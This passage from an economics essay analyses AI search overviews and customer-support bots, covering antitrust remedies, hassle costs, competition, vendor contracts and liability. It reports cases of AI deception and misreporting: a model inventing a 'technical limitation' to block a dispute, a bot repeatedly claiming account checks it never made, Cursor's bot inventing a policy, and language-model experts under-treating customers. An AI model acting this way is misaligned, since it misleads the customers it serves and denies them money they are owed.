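If overviews increase neither searches nor ad clicks, Google's reason for paying to produce them is unclear. In these data, the extra revenue per answer, *s* in the condition for deployment, looks close to zero, or negative after computing costs.

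But the experiment could easily have missed a gain that matters to Google. People without overviews made about 5 fewer searches each than people with them, who averaged 98, and the margin of error runs from 22 fewer to 12 more. The estimate for advertisements is also imprecise. With only two ad clicks per hundred searches, one extra click in every 500 searches would be a 10 percent increase. *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), the registered plan for the experiment, set a target of about 1,500 participants, and a larger sample would have narrowed these margins.

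Google may also be looking much further ahead than two weeks. If it expects people who like instant answers to move gradually to chatbots such as ChatGPT, overviews could be worth their cost because they keep those people on Google, even if they add no revenue today. Alphabet's investors had a similar worry in 2023, when they seemed more afraid of Google falling behind than of its errors. The experiment doesn't test this motive. It shows only that a quick gain from advertising isn't needed to explain the decision and probably isn't the main reason for it.

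Two weeks is also too short for a reputation to suffer much. A typical participant made about 98 searches and would have seen about 41 overviews. At the 9 percent error rate from Oumi's quiz, fewer than four of those would have been wrong. A participant who noticed three in ten errors would have caught about one. One error is weak evidence even for a careful user, and participants had been seeing overviews for many months before the experiment began.

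The unchanged satisfaction scores don't measure accuracy. A user who believes a false date in an overview thinks she has found her answer easily and has no reason to complain. If overviews misled some people and saved others time, the effects could also cancel out in the average. But users who lost the overviews were just as satisfied without them, which weakens the claim that overviews are worth having despite their errors. Agarwal and Sen similarly conclude that overviews take visits away from publishers without measurably improving users' experience. People may still have saved a few seconds per search without rating Google any higher.

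### Users who do leave

Many more people in the group that Agarwal and Sen sent to AI Mode uninstalled the extension, although doing so before the two weeks were up meant losing a bonus. Some installed other extensions that forced Google to show a plain page of links. Those who stayed rated their satisfaction with Google more than a point lower, at about 2.9 out of five. Since the people who disliked AI Mode most had probably left, the average opinion across the whole group was likely worse.

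The dropout makes it hard to measure AI Mode's effect on clicks, but it is evidence that people will go to some trouble to avoid a search page they dislike, even when staying would earn them money. AI Mode visibly changed every search, whereas a false sentence in an overview looks the same as a true one. Those who left seem to have been avoiding an unfamiliar page, and nothing in the study suggests that they had noticed mistakes.

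DuckDuckGo, a small search engine that offers a version without AI, reportedly grew after Google redesigned its search page in May 2026. This looks like the same reaction on a larger scale. It shows that some people will change search engines to avoid AI answers, and for them *q* is clearly above zero. But there are probably few of them. When Allcott and colleagues ran their experiment, Google and Bing together had 93 percent of searches on American computers, so a competitor could double in size and hardly affect Google.

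Chatbots are a bigger threat, because people can use them without changing any default. Someone can ask ChatGPT a difficult question and go back to Google to find a shop. Search engine market share figures miss this shift, since no search engine gains what Google loses. One would also expect this pattern from Moulton's reply, with people taking some tasks elsewhere but still using Google.

Even so, users who switch from Google to a chatbot may not be leaving because of wrong answers. Chatbots make errors too, and these users may just prefer a direct answer. If Google loses users for that reason, its natural response is to show more AI answers, whether or not they are more accurate.

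### What the US courts have changed

In the American case, *United States v. Google LLC*, Judge Mehta decided in September 2025 what Google must do about its monopoly. Google had paid billions to browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make its search engine the default on their products (Mehta, 2025). Mehta banned exclusive contracts of this kind and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. But he let Google keep paying to be the default, and he refused to make it sell Chrome.

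In its *Memorandum Opinion* of 5 December 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia settled the details of the judgment, which limits default contracts to one year. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government followed in February.

Allcott and colleagues' model suggests that few users would switch search engines if Google shared its data with Bing. With all of Google's data on searches and clicks, people would click Bing's top result in 24.8 percent of searches, up from 23.5 percent. Most Google users would never find out about the improvement, and Google's market share would not change. The researchers consider this their most speculative result because it depends on strong assumptions about how much extra data improves a search engine.

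Other remedies would have more effect in the model, but some would hurt users. Asking people to choose a search engine when they first open Chrome would lower Google's share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default everywhere would lower it by 39 points, but it would cost users about $73 each per year because many people who strongly prefer Google would never get around to switching back. The most promising remedy would make Bing the default for two weeks and then ask people to choose. This would lower Google's share by about 15 points and leave users no worse off on average.

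The court ordered nothing like that trial period. One-year contracts could produce something similar by accident, if a competitor outbids Google to be a browser's default search engine and the browser's users find they like the replacement. But Google can bid again every year, and it has far more advertising income to bid with.

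## Why is a firm's own support bot even harder to punish?

A Google user who distrusts an AI overview can ask another search engine, but a customer with a disputed phone bill can only ask the phone company. She has already chosen the company by the time she finds out how good its support is, and she may not dispute another bill for years.

Even a careful buyer has little reason to think about support before signing a contract. Suppose one phone contract in twenty leads to a dispute over $60, and a bad assistant is 20 percentage points more likely than a good one to give a false answer that costs the customer the money. Good support is then worth 0.05 × 0.2 × $60 = 60 cents to her when she signs, which few people would notice among the differences in price and coverage.

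### Support as a hidden add-on

Printers pose the same problem, because people compare the prices of the machines and discover the price of ink later. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson (2006) call a feature "shrouded" if a firm hides it even though revealing it would cost almost nothing. They cite a survey in which only 3 percent of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine. In another survey, half of the British respondents knew nothing about the fees for common services at their own bank.

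A competitor that exposes a hidden cost may not win the customers. Gabaix and Laibson explain why, using the example of a hotel room that costs Hilton $100 to supply. The typical guest spends another $20 on extras such as parking and phone calls, which in the example cost Hilton nothing, so competition pushes the advertised price down to $80. A rival with free extras has to charge $100. If the rival tells Hilton's guests about the extras, they can still stay at Hilton and avoid the charges by taking a taxi and using their own phones. Including $10 for the inconvenience, the stay costs them $90, which is still less than the rival charges, so the rival doesn't win them.

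Support fits the definition, which covers any hidden feature of a continuing relationship with a firm. Suppose a shop can support each phone it sells with staff for $10 or with an assistant for $2, and competition passes the $8 saving on to buyers. The assistant's errors cost the average buyer $12. Someone who never thinks about support buys the cheaper phone and ends up $4 worse off. If a competitor warns her, she may still buy the cheaper phone and protect herself, for example by paying with a credit card so she can dispute the charge through her bank. If that takes $3 worth of trouble, she is still $5 better off than if she paid for staffed support, and the competitor gains nothing from the warning.

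If she can't get around the assistant that way, she will pay $8 to avoid $12 of harm, so the warning works as long as she believes it. A hotel can prove that its parking is free by printing the price, but a shop's promise of excellent support is less convincing because any shop can make it.

### How hassle saves refunds

Bad support can save a firm refunds as well as wages. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) analyses help desks with more than one level. First-level agents can offer only limited compensation, and a customer who wants more has to take her claim to a manager. The time and annoyance of doing so are her hassle cost. *Why is customer service so bad?* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) describes an Indian call centre for a seller of language courses. The centre forbade its first-level agents to give any refunds, and callers who insisted had to ring the American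 headquarters during business hours.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, a firm owes refunds to 1,000 customers, in amounts spread evenly between $0 and $100. First-level agents cannot pay refunds, managers pay every valid claim in full, and reaching a manager takes $30 worth of trouble. The 300 customers with claims below $30 give up. Their claims average $15, so the firm saves $4,500. The other 700 get their money but go to $21,000 worth of trouble, so customers lose $25,500 in total, far more than the firm saves. If reaching a manager took $60 worth of trouble, 600 customers would give up and the firm would save $18,000.

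Whether the extra level is worth adding depends on how many customers it drives away. The $4,500 is $4.50 per claimant, so if a customer is worth $200 in future profit, the level pays only if it drives away fewer than 2.25 percent of claimants. A cable company whose customers have nowhere else to go can count on staying below that, but a private bank probably can't. According to a University of Minnesota summary, firms that need customers to stay for years use fewer levels and probably charge higher prices to cover the refunds.

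Some hassle also benefits honest customers, because it deters people with invented claims. A shop that asks customers to bring in a faulty laptop will put off someone whose laptop works. But hassle burdens some honest customers more than others. Older customers, for example, generally find online complaint procedures harder, so they are more likely to give up money that a firm owes them.

The evidence behind the theory is limited. Dukes and Zhu interviewed call-centre managers and studied incentives at more than a dozen companies, but according to the Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'*, they relied on anecdotes and published reports and did not measure service across industries. Their work shows that extra levels of support can be profitable, but not how many firms create them for that reason or how many customers give up.

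Chatbots can take over the first level of customer support. In *Why bad customer service won't improve anytime soon* (2019), Dukes and Zhu described companies that already used them this way, with software that judged callers' anger from their voices and transferred those who seemed likely to leave. The transfer itself can be a hassle, because customers who move from a chatbot to a person often have to start again, according to *Customer Service Operations*.

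### When the assistant wrongly refuses

An honest first-level agent explains that he can't give a refund but a manager might. An assistant that convincingly but falsely says the company owes nothing can make a customer drop even a large claim, while ordinary hassle discourages only small ones. She will pursue a claim only if its value, multiplied by her estimate of the chance of winning, exceeds the hassle. With $30 of hassle, a customer who is 90 percent sure of her case pursues any claim above about $33. If the false answer lowers her confidence to 20 percent, she pursues only claims above $150. No claim in the example is that large, so all 1,000 customers would give up, including those with claims of nearly $100.

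Such an error can even be profitable. In the worked example from the section on when deployment pays, the average error cost the firm $16.50 in lost customers and compensation. If the bot wrongly refuses a $150 refund, the firm keeps the $150 and gains $133.50 after that cost. Even if the firm repaid everyone who noticed, it would still profit unless customers noticed about four in five of these errors.

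By contrast, a customer who is wrongly promised money will try to collect it, as Air Canada discovered when a tribunal held it to its chatbot's account of its fare rules. A firm will therefore hear about most errors that favour customers but few that favour itself. If it corrects only the errors it hears about, its assistant will gradually become more likely to refuse valid claims, even though nobody intended this.

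All this is inference, because Dukes and Zhu modelled agents with limited authority, not agents who make false statements, and the field experiments described below did not count refunds that customers failed to claim. But false refusals do happen, and human agents make them too. The British consumer group Which? tested the online chat services of seven large retailers and found that all gave inconsistent and often incorrect advice about faulty goods. When Which? asked a live agent at John Lewis about a fridge that had failed after eight months, the agent pointed to the manufacturer and gave the false impression that the customer had no rights against the shop.

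Language models can invent reasons for a refusal. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) simulated a billing chat in which a customer who had already received a refund still wanted to open a formal dispute. The model Kimi-K2.5 replied that the system would automatically reject the dispute, and called this "a technical limitation". Nothing in the policy it had been given supported that. The company owed this customer nothing more, but the same reply could have stopped a customer with a valid claim.

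Assistants can also wear customers down without refusing. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests assistants on simulated customers. One model, Muse Glimmer 30B, said in seven consecutive replies that it would look up an account or check a purchase, and never did. It used none of its software tools in 45.5 percent of its 1,452 support conversations. Qwen 3.8 27B used them in every conversation, and none of the other models with comparable records went without them in more than nine conversations. How much hassle customers face therefore depends partly on which model the firm buys.

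### Advising agents and replacing them

The best-known field study of AI in support is *Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025). It covered 5,179 support agents, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review. The company introduced an AI adviser in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet. Agents with the adviser resolved about 14 percent more issues per hour, according to the working-paper figure in *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). New and less skilled agents gained the most, and the best agents gained little.

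Firms can't expect the same gains from a bot that replaces their agents. The adviser seems to have worked by passing on the habits of the best agents to weaker ones, and a firm without agents has nobody to pass them on to. The agents also decided what to send to customers. If an AI gets 9 percent of its suggestions wrong and agents catch two-thirds of these errors, 3 percent of customers receive a wrong answer. Without the agents, 9 percent do.

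Giving human agents AI advice doesn't help everywhere, either. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, randomly gave human agents at Alibaba's shopping site Taobao an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Chats became shorter and ratings rose, but customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. The best fifth of agents got lower ratings and more repeat contacts. They seem to have shifted their attention to other chats they had open, and so replied more slowly.

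Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied a setup much closer to replacement on the same site. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 support workers to supervise an AI that answered customers itself. The AI handled only standard requests, about 6 percent of chats, and the workers answered everything else. On standard requests, chats became about 15 percent shorter and ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same issue within a week did not change significantly, though it rose in an alternative analysis by the hour.

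The researchers then compared each chat that the AI started with a similar one that a person handled throughout. (They read changes in logarithms as percentages, which turns a 48 percent reduction in duration into 64.6 percent, so the table converts their figures.)

| What happened in the chat | Share of AI chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | −0.86 |
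| Software flagged a problem beyond the AI's ability | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| The supervisor stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | 10% longer | Perhaps 3 points lower | −0.52 |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 50% longer | 6 points higher | −0.93 |

Human workers could repair the AI's technical failures, although it took longer. They did much worse once a customer was frustrated. In those chats they wrote fewer messages and made less effort to find a solution, possibly because they thought they could not win the customer back. Their pay for standard requests also depended only on the number of chats, not on quality. These comparisons are less reliable than the randomised ones, because customers who became frustrated with the AI may have been harder to please anyway.

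Wang and colleagues think customers rated the AI lower because of how it communicates, since customers served by the AI alone came back no more often than customers served by people. But a customer who believes a false refusal, or gives up in annoyance, doesn't come back either, so the number of repeat contacts doesn't show whether problems were solved or abandoned. The ratings are also incomplete, since customers rated only 17 percent of chats.

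Alibaba gave the system to all its support workers the day after the experiment ended, even though satisfaction with the AI's own chats had clearly dropped. The firm may have decided this before anyone had analysed the results. Supervising workers also got slightly better ratings on the chats they handled themselves, and average ratings across all chats did not fall.

### Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Cursor

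Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, introduced its support assistant in February 2024. According to Contrary Research, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, which made up two-thirds of Klarna's service chats and equaled the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, Finextra reports, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost and that "what you end up having is lower quality". Klarna began hiring people again, on flexible terms that he compared to driving for Uber.

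But Klarna kept the assistant. Siemiatkowski denied any retreat and said the assistant was still handling 1.3 million requests a month, according to OODA Loop. By late 2025, Klarna claimed that the assistant had saved $60 million and was doing the work of 853 agents, Customer Experience Dive reports. Spending on customer service and operations still rose 19 percent in the third quarter, from $42 million to $50 million, while revenue grew 26 percent. In *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Mitchell, 2026), Siemiatkowski describes AI giving basic service and people giving "VIP" service.

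Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, said customers had complained of generic answers and of an assistant that couldn't handle complicated questions. But there is little sign that they left. Klarna had 32 percent more active users in the third quarter of 2025 than a year before. In the same quarter of 2026, its purchase volume was still growing, by 24 percent in the United States and 7 percent elsewhere, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026). Rapid growth could hide some departures, but Klarna's customers had more power to punish it than most, because a shopper can choose another way to pay at the next checkout. Klarna's own management decided the quality was too low.

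Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned to cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI service, but it withdrew the cuts in 2025 when calls to staff rose instead of falling, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026). The bank could see the failure in its call volume and had to pay staff to answer the calls. Customers who get a useless answer call a person, but convincing false answers don't show up in call volume because customers who believe them have no reason to call.

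Other firms have also miscalculated the saving. 虎嗅网 reports a February 2026 survey by the career-services company Careerminds of 600 personnel managers who had taken part in layoffs. At 54.6 percent of the companies, AI-driven job cuts were not worthwhile because the AI needed more human supervision than expected. Careerminds works with companies that lay people off, so it has some interest in the subject. The result fits the earlier prediction that managers who overestimate the saving will change course when they see the accounts, but it does not show that they would do so because customers had received false answers.

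Cursor's customers punished the company themselves. In April 2025, users of the code editor found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them asked support, and an AI using the name "Sam" replied that a subscription covered only one device. Cursor had no such rule. Users shared their experiences on Reddit, and some said they were cancelling. Cofounder Michael Truell then apologised there and explained that a bot had written the reply.

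This error was unusually easy to catch. Many programmers work on more than one computer, so the supposed rule affected a lot of people at once, and they already talked to one another online. They paid by subscription and could switch to another editor. The false rule also cost Cursor sales immediately, which gave the firm a strong reason to correct it. By contrast, when a bot wrongly refuses a refund, the customer usually faces the problem alone, and the firm keeps her money.

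### Why unhappy customers stay

People disliked customer service long before language models. Dukes and Zhu cite a 2017 survey by Arizona State University's business school and a consultancy in which more than three-quarters of people who had complained to a company were less than satisfied with its customer service department. In CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, Siemiatkowski argues that customers are often happier with AI for basic tasks, such as checking whether a payment has gone through. The Taobao experiment suggests otherwise, since ratings fell even though the AI handled only standard requests. However, that system dates from 2024.

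A firm may lose very few customers even if most people who use its support assistant dislike it. Suppose one customer in ten contacts support each year, 75 percent of them dislike the assistant, and one in ten of those leaves because of it. The firm then loses 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.75 percent of its customers a year. In a survey of people who had used the assistant, three-quarters would say they disliked it.

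Customers who want to leave also need somewhere better to go. Complaints against American airlines rose by 9 percent to a record in 2024, according to Marketplace's *Why it feels like customer service is on the decline* (2025), but four airlines control 80 percent of domestic air travel. Financial History (2024), drawing on Dukes, explains that when a market has only a few large firms and one moves its support to chatbots, the others have a reason to follow. An angry customer who switches may then find that the new firm uses a bot too. She may also put up with the bot because the next ticket is cheap and she doesn't expect to need help.

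Some people do choose a company for its support. Resolver's *Artificial Incompetence*, a collection of consumers' complaints about AI support, includes a woman named Heather who picked her gym because she could deal with real people there. The collection can't show how common this is, because the people in it all have a grievance. But Heather had not yet joined, so she could compare gyms and act on her preference in a way that a member with a disputed bill cannot.

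## Does competition make assistants more accurate?

Competition would push firms towards accurate assistants if enough people compared support before signing up, as Heather did. Even then, firms would cater to only some customers. In a 1975 article in *The Bell Journal of Economics*, the economist Michael Spence argued that prices don't reflect how much a firm's committed customers value quality. A firm has most reason to please its marginal customers, who are only just willing to buy, because the others will buy anyway.

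Suppose an assistant is worth $28 a month to each of 50 professionals and $20 to each of 50 hobbyists. Checking its answers would cost the firm $5 per subscriber and would be worth another $15 to a professional but only $2 to a hobbyist. Ignoring other costs, the firm earns most by selling unchecked answers to everyone at $20, for $2,000 a month. If it checked them, it could charge only $22 without losing the hobbyists, and would earn $1,700. Selling checked answers to professionals alone, at $43, would earn $1,900. So nobody gets checked answers, although checking is worth an average of $8.50 per subscriber and costs $5.

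The firm could earn more by selling both versions and charging $35 for the checked one, which the professionals would pay. But that works only if they can tell that somebody checked the answers.

Spence's article is about a monopoly, but competing firms have a similar reason to focus on the customers who might switch. If professionals have built their work around one assistant and only hobbyists shop around, competition does little for accuracy. It could raise accuracy a good deal, even beyond what the average customer would pay for, if the professionals shop around. In search, where default settings keep most people from switching, the users most likely to leave may care more about speed than accuracy.

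### Competing on what customers can see

Customers can usually compare the price, interface and speed of AI services. But according to *AI as a Credence Good*, by Zhang, Li and Bao, they often can't judge how reliable a service is, even after using it. Suppose a firm can spend $1 per user on making its assistant either faster, which is worth $2 to each user, or more accurate, which is worth $6. If users notice all of the gain in speed but only a fifth of the gain in accuracy, the extra accuracy seems worth only $1.20 to them, and the firm wins more customers by spending on speed. Stronger competition makes this worse, because users then switch more readily for improvements they can see.

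Competition weakens further when users misjudge the risk. Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimate the accuracy of fluent answers. If users believe that every assistant is wrong 2 percent of the time, a firm that cuts its error rate from 9 to 5 percent gains no customers. Advertising the improvement may not convince them, because some firms make false claims. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) gives the example of DoNotPay, which marketed itself as the "world's first robot lawyer" and falsely claimed that it could replace human legal expertise.

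Price competition can even lower quality, by making improvements less profitable. Qian and colleagues study a theoretical market in which two competing operators adapt a developer's model with their own data. To adapt a model for the legal assistant CoCounsel, lawyers and engineers spent six months refining a set of about 30,000 legal questions. Suppose such work costs $80,000 and attracts 10,000 customers. The operator recovers the cost if each customer brings in $10 of profit, but not if competition has cut that to $6.

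In the model, policies that strengthen price competition therefore help consumers only when computing or preparing data is expensive, presumably because operators then adapt little anyway. Policies that strengthen competition on quality always help consumers but reduce operators' profits.

Competition also affects when firms deploy. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiment. For example, an airline might wait to see how a competitor's chatbot performs, but if every airline waits, there is no experiment to learn from.

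### One developer and several travel agencies

A more hopeful argument is that competition makes operators spend more on preventing errors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer and several competing operators that use its language model, such as travel agencies with customer chatbots. An agency's reputation would suffer if its chatbot gave unqualified legal advice to a customer who asked about cancelling a booking.

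The developer first decides how much to spend on training the model to avoid such errors. Each agency then bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model. Next, the agencies can train the model further on their own data. Finally, they compete by deciding how many trips to sell.

The developer's training helps every agency, but its examples fit an agency's work less well than the agency's own. In the model, 10,000 of the developer's examples might do only as much good as 100 of the agency's. Let *N* be all the useful training behind an agency's chatbot, counted in the agency's own examples, which cost *λ* each. In a simple case, errors cost the agency *b*/*N* per trip sold, so doubling the training halves the cost. Let *A* be the profit the agency gains when its cost per trip falls by a dollar. One more example is then worth *Ab*/*N*² to the agency, which adds examples until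 this equals *λ*. That gives

*N* = √(*Ab*/*λ*)

Competition affects accuracy through *A*. An agency with lower costs sells more trips, taking some of those sales from its rivals. With four agencies selling moderately similar trips, half of the profit an agency gains this way comes out of its rivals' profits. The agencies would earn more in total if they all agreed to train less, but each gains by training more.

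The table applies Tsoy's formulas to four agencies. Training is scaled so that 100 is the amount that would maximise the industry's total profit. Similarity runs from 0, for unrelated products, to 1, for identical ones.

| Similarity of the agencies' trips | Best for industry profit | Chosen by competing agencies | Best for firms and customers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 141 | 150 |
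| 0.8 | 100 | 173 | 164 |

The last column includes what customers gain from cheaper trips, but not the harm errors do to them, so the agencies may still train too little even when their trips are very similar.

More competitors don't necessarily lead to more training. An agency with more rivals sells fewer trips, so each training example saves it less. With a similarity of 0.5, the formula gives each of ten agencies about a third less training than it gives each of two.

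In this model, the developer pays none of the cost of errors, but it can charge more for a safer assistant. Suppose $100,000 of extra training would save each of four agencies $40,000, or $160,000 in all. The developer has already spent the money when bargaining starts, so an agency with equal bargaining power pays it only half of the saving. The developer would collect $80,000 and lose $20,000, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would be willing to cover the full cost together, but each bargains alone. If ten agencies each saved $40,000, the developer would collect $200,000 and go ahead.

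This shortfall doesn't always make the chatbots less accurate. As long as the agencies do some training of their own, they make up exactly what the developer leaves out, but each agency then pays for training that the developer could have done once for all of them. If the developer does all the training, a shortfall does reduce accuracy. The developer may instead train too much, though, because the agencies' rivalry raises what they will pay for a better model.

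Competition between developers would lower the fees in Tsoy's model without changing the amount of training. However, the simplest version with competing developers pairs them with operators at random, so a developer can't win business with a more accurate model, as real developers try to do.

The most important assumption is that errors already cost the agencies money, through lost reputation or fines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and an assistant's errors are often all three. In the worked example from the section on when deployment pays, the average error did $150 of harm and cost the firm $16.50, or 11 percent of the harm. By the formula above, a firm that bears 11 percent of the harm trains its assistant only a third as much as one that bears all of it, and has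 three times the error rate. If competition then raises training by 41 percent, as in the first row of the table, the firm still does less than half as much training as a cartel that bore all the harm.

### Markets made of language models

Economists have also let language models compete as sellers of a credence good. Four experts offer treatment to four customers. Half of the customers' problems are small and half are big, and only the experts can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert $2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs $6 and solves both kinds. A solved problem is worth $10 to the customer, who can also stay out of the market and earn $1.60. A firm faces a choice similar to the expert's when it decides whether to use a cheap model or an expensive one to answer a hard question.

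Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, filled all eight roles with copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that met only once. No customer hired an expert unless a rule forced experts to solve the customer's problem. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, then used GPT-5.1 and let the same eight agents meet for 16 rounds. Prices fell in the early rounds and most customers began to buy, but the experts' honesty depended almost entirely on their instructions. The table compares the agents with people who had played a very similar game in an earlier experiment. Its prices come from markets where customers couldn't recognise an expert from one round to the next.

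| Experts | Average price paid | Under-treated big problems, experts not recognisable | Under-treated big problems, experts recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | $5.35 | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | $4.66 | 99.8% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | $3.95 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | $4.37 | 2% | 5% |

Competition lowered the visible price but did not improve the treatment, which customers couldn't see. The GPT customers chose mostly by price and didn't work out from the prices what an expert stood to gain by cheating. When they could recognise self-interested experts, they earned an average of 87 cents a round, less than the $1.60 they would have made by staying out of the market.

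Both sides of these markets were language models, so the results are weak evidence about how people choose between assistants. The models were also given their motives in a prompt, unlike real managers. And standard theory predicts cheating even among rational players, because everyone knows which round is the last. An expert has no reason to be honest in round 16, so customers expect dishonesty then whatever happens in round 15. That leaves the expert no reason to be honest in round 15 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

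Erlei's earlier study also included markets in which human customers faced Claude experts. Without a liability rule, customers were less willing to hire Claude experts than human ones, yet the Claude experts earned more, at the customers' expense. In one version, the Claude experts received data on how people had behaved in earlier markets. When customers could verify which treatment they got, these experts set prices that attracted more customers, but then under-treated on a large scale.

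Competition did work when customers could see what they were choosing. In another version, human experts could hand their decisions to an AI and pick its objective, and many told it to maximise the combined payoff of expert and customer. When customers could see the objectives, these experts won business from self-interested ones and the market became much more efficient, but the gain disappeared if the objectives were hidden.

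### Buyers who can test the product

A firm that buys a support bot can learn much more about it than its customers can. It can test two vendors' bots on past customer questions, read the transcripts and write its requirements into a contract. If its staff mark 1,000 answers from each bot, they can fairly reliably tell an error rate of 6 percent from one of 9 percent, which a customer cannot do by asking ten questions.

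Vendors therefore have good reason to compete on accuracy, but only on the kinds of accuracy their buyers want. In the worked example, the firm would pay a vendor up to $16.50 to prevent an average error, and nothing to prevent a false refusal that saves it a refund.

A firm can tie the vendor's income to the bot's performance by paying only for the conversations that the bot resolves. A fee per message would reward long conversations, and a flat monthly fee would give the vendor little reason to improve the bot until the contract came up for renewal.

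"Resolved" is hard to define. A contract might count any conversation in which the customer doesn't ask for a person and doesn't come back within two days. Customers who give up or believe a false answer then count as successes. Suppose the vendor gets $1 per resolution and the bot's best guess at some question has a 30 percent chance of being right. If the bot passes the question to staff, the vendor earns nothing. If it guesses, and customers notice only three in ten wrong answers, the vendor earns an average of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79 cents. The contract therefore rewards guessing, as does a test that gives no credit for "I don't know".

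The buyer could correct this by checking a sample of conversations and charging a penalty for each wrong answer it finds. If it checked 5 percent of conversations, the penalty would have to be about $23 to make that guess unprofitable (0.79 ÷ (0.7 × 0.05)).

A vendor can also raise the count by hiding the option to speak to a person. Suppose 300 customers in every 1,000 ask for a person, and 100 of them would give up if the option were harder to find. The vendor earns another $100 without improving any answers. The buyer might not object, because it saves $800 at $8 per staffed contact.

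A service guarantee sets a target and refunds part of the fee if the vendor misses it. Suppose a vendor charges $10,000 a month and refunds 10 percent if fewer than 95 percent of a sample of answers are correct. A vendor that misses the target one month in twenty loses an average of $50 a month, while one that misses it twelve months in twenty loses $600. Because the guarantee costs the better vendor less, buyers can take it as a sign of quality. It works less well as an incentive to improve, because avoiding the refund saves a vendor at most $1,000 a month and the guarantee doesn't reward accuracy above 95 percent. Guarantees that cover only speed or availability don't improve accuracy.

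An indemnity commits the vendor to paying claims that others bring against the buyer, so the vendor has a reason to prevent the errors that lead to claims. In the worked example, customers notice 30 percent of errors and get compensation for a tenth of those. A full indemnity would therefore cost the vendor 0.3 × 0.1 × $150 = $4.50 per error, or 3 percent of the $150 harm. The buyer would also have less reason to check the bot's answers, since the vendor would pay for part of the damage.

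Customers take no part in negotiating these contracts. When wrongly refusing a customer a refund saves the buyer money and earns the vendor a fee, neither company has a financial reason to look for the error.

### Better models without compulsion

Repeated tests of AI Overviews and banking assistants showed that assistants have become more accurate, mostly without any law requiring it. Competition between search engines can hardly be the main reason Google improved, since so few of its users leave. Canada's tax agency has no competitors, yet it also reported better answers from its new chatbot.

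Competition between developers is a more likely cause. Google's gain followed a change of model, and developers sell such models for many kinds of work besides search and support. Programmers, for example, often find out within minutes whether an AI's code runs, so developers have to compete on correctness. Search pages and support bots then probably benefit from improvements that developers made for more demanding buyers. Bad publicity and the fear of lawsuits may also have helped, and the accuracy figures alone can't separate these causes.

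Accuracy would also rise if training became cheaper, even if competition stayed the same. In the simple case of Tsoy's model, halving the cost of training examples leads a firm to use 41 percent more of them, which cuts its errors by 29 percent. These percentages are the same whether the firm bears all of the harm or only 11 percent of it, so however cheap training becomes, a firm that bears 11 percent still makes three times as many errors as one that bears all of it.

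## What does legal liability change, and who should bear it?

The firm in the worked example bears 11 percent of the harm its assistant's errors cause, and courts can raise that share. If a false answer costs a customer $150 and a court makes the firm repay her, the loss falls on the firm, which decided how carefully to check. In the condition for profitable deployment, liability raises *r*, the chance that the firm compensates a noticed error, from the example's one in ten.

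A higher *r* can make checking profitable well before it makes deployment unprofitable. The reviewer, who costs $1 a contact and catches 80 percent of the extra errors, saved the firm only 66 cents a contact. If the firm compensated 30 percent of noticed errors, the average error would cost it 0.3 × ($40 + 0.3 × $150) = $25.50, and the reviewer would save it $1.02 a contact. Hiring the reviewer would cut the harm to customers from $7.50 to $1.50 a contact. The assistant would still save $4 a contact after the reviewer's pay, which is more than the remaining harm, so society would gain too.

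Even 30 percent is hard to reach, because most claims are small. A customer who has lost $150 can't sensibly pay a lawyer, and the claim may not be worth an evening spent finding the chat transcript and writing letters. Lawyers sometimes pool small claims in a class action, but an assistant words each answer afresh, so each customer may have to prove a different false statement. Customers also don't claim for errors they haven't noticed, so a firm that compensated everyone who noticed would still pay for only three errors in ten. Liability therefore depends on *d*, just as reputation does.

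### Making noticed errors pay for the rest

Economists usually recommend multiplying damages by 1/*d*, a rule A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell set out in a 1998 article on punitive damages. In the example, a court would award $150 ÷ 0.3 = $500 for each noticed error instead of $150. The firm's cost per contact would then be 0.05 × 0.3 × ($40 + $500) = $8.10, of which $7.50 is the harm to customers and 60 cents is lost business. An unchecked assistant that saves $5 a contact would no longer be worth deploying.

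The table compares this rule with weaker ones and includes the option of hiring the reviewer.

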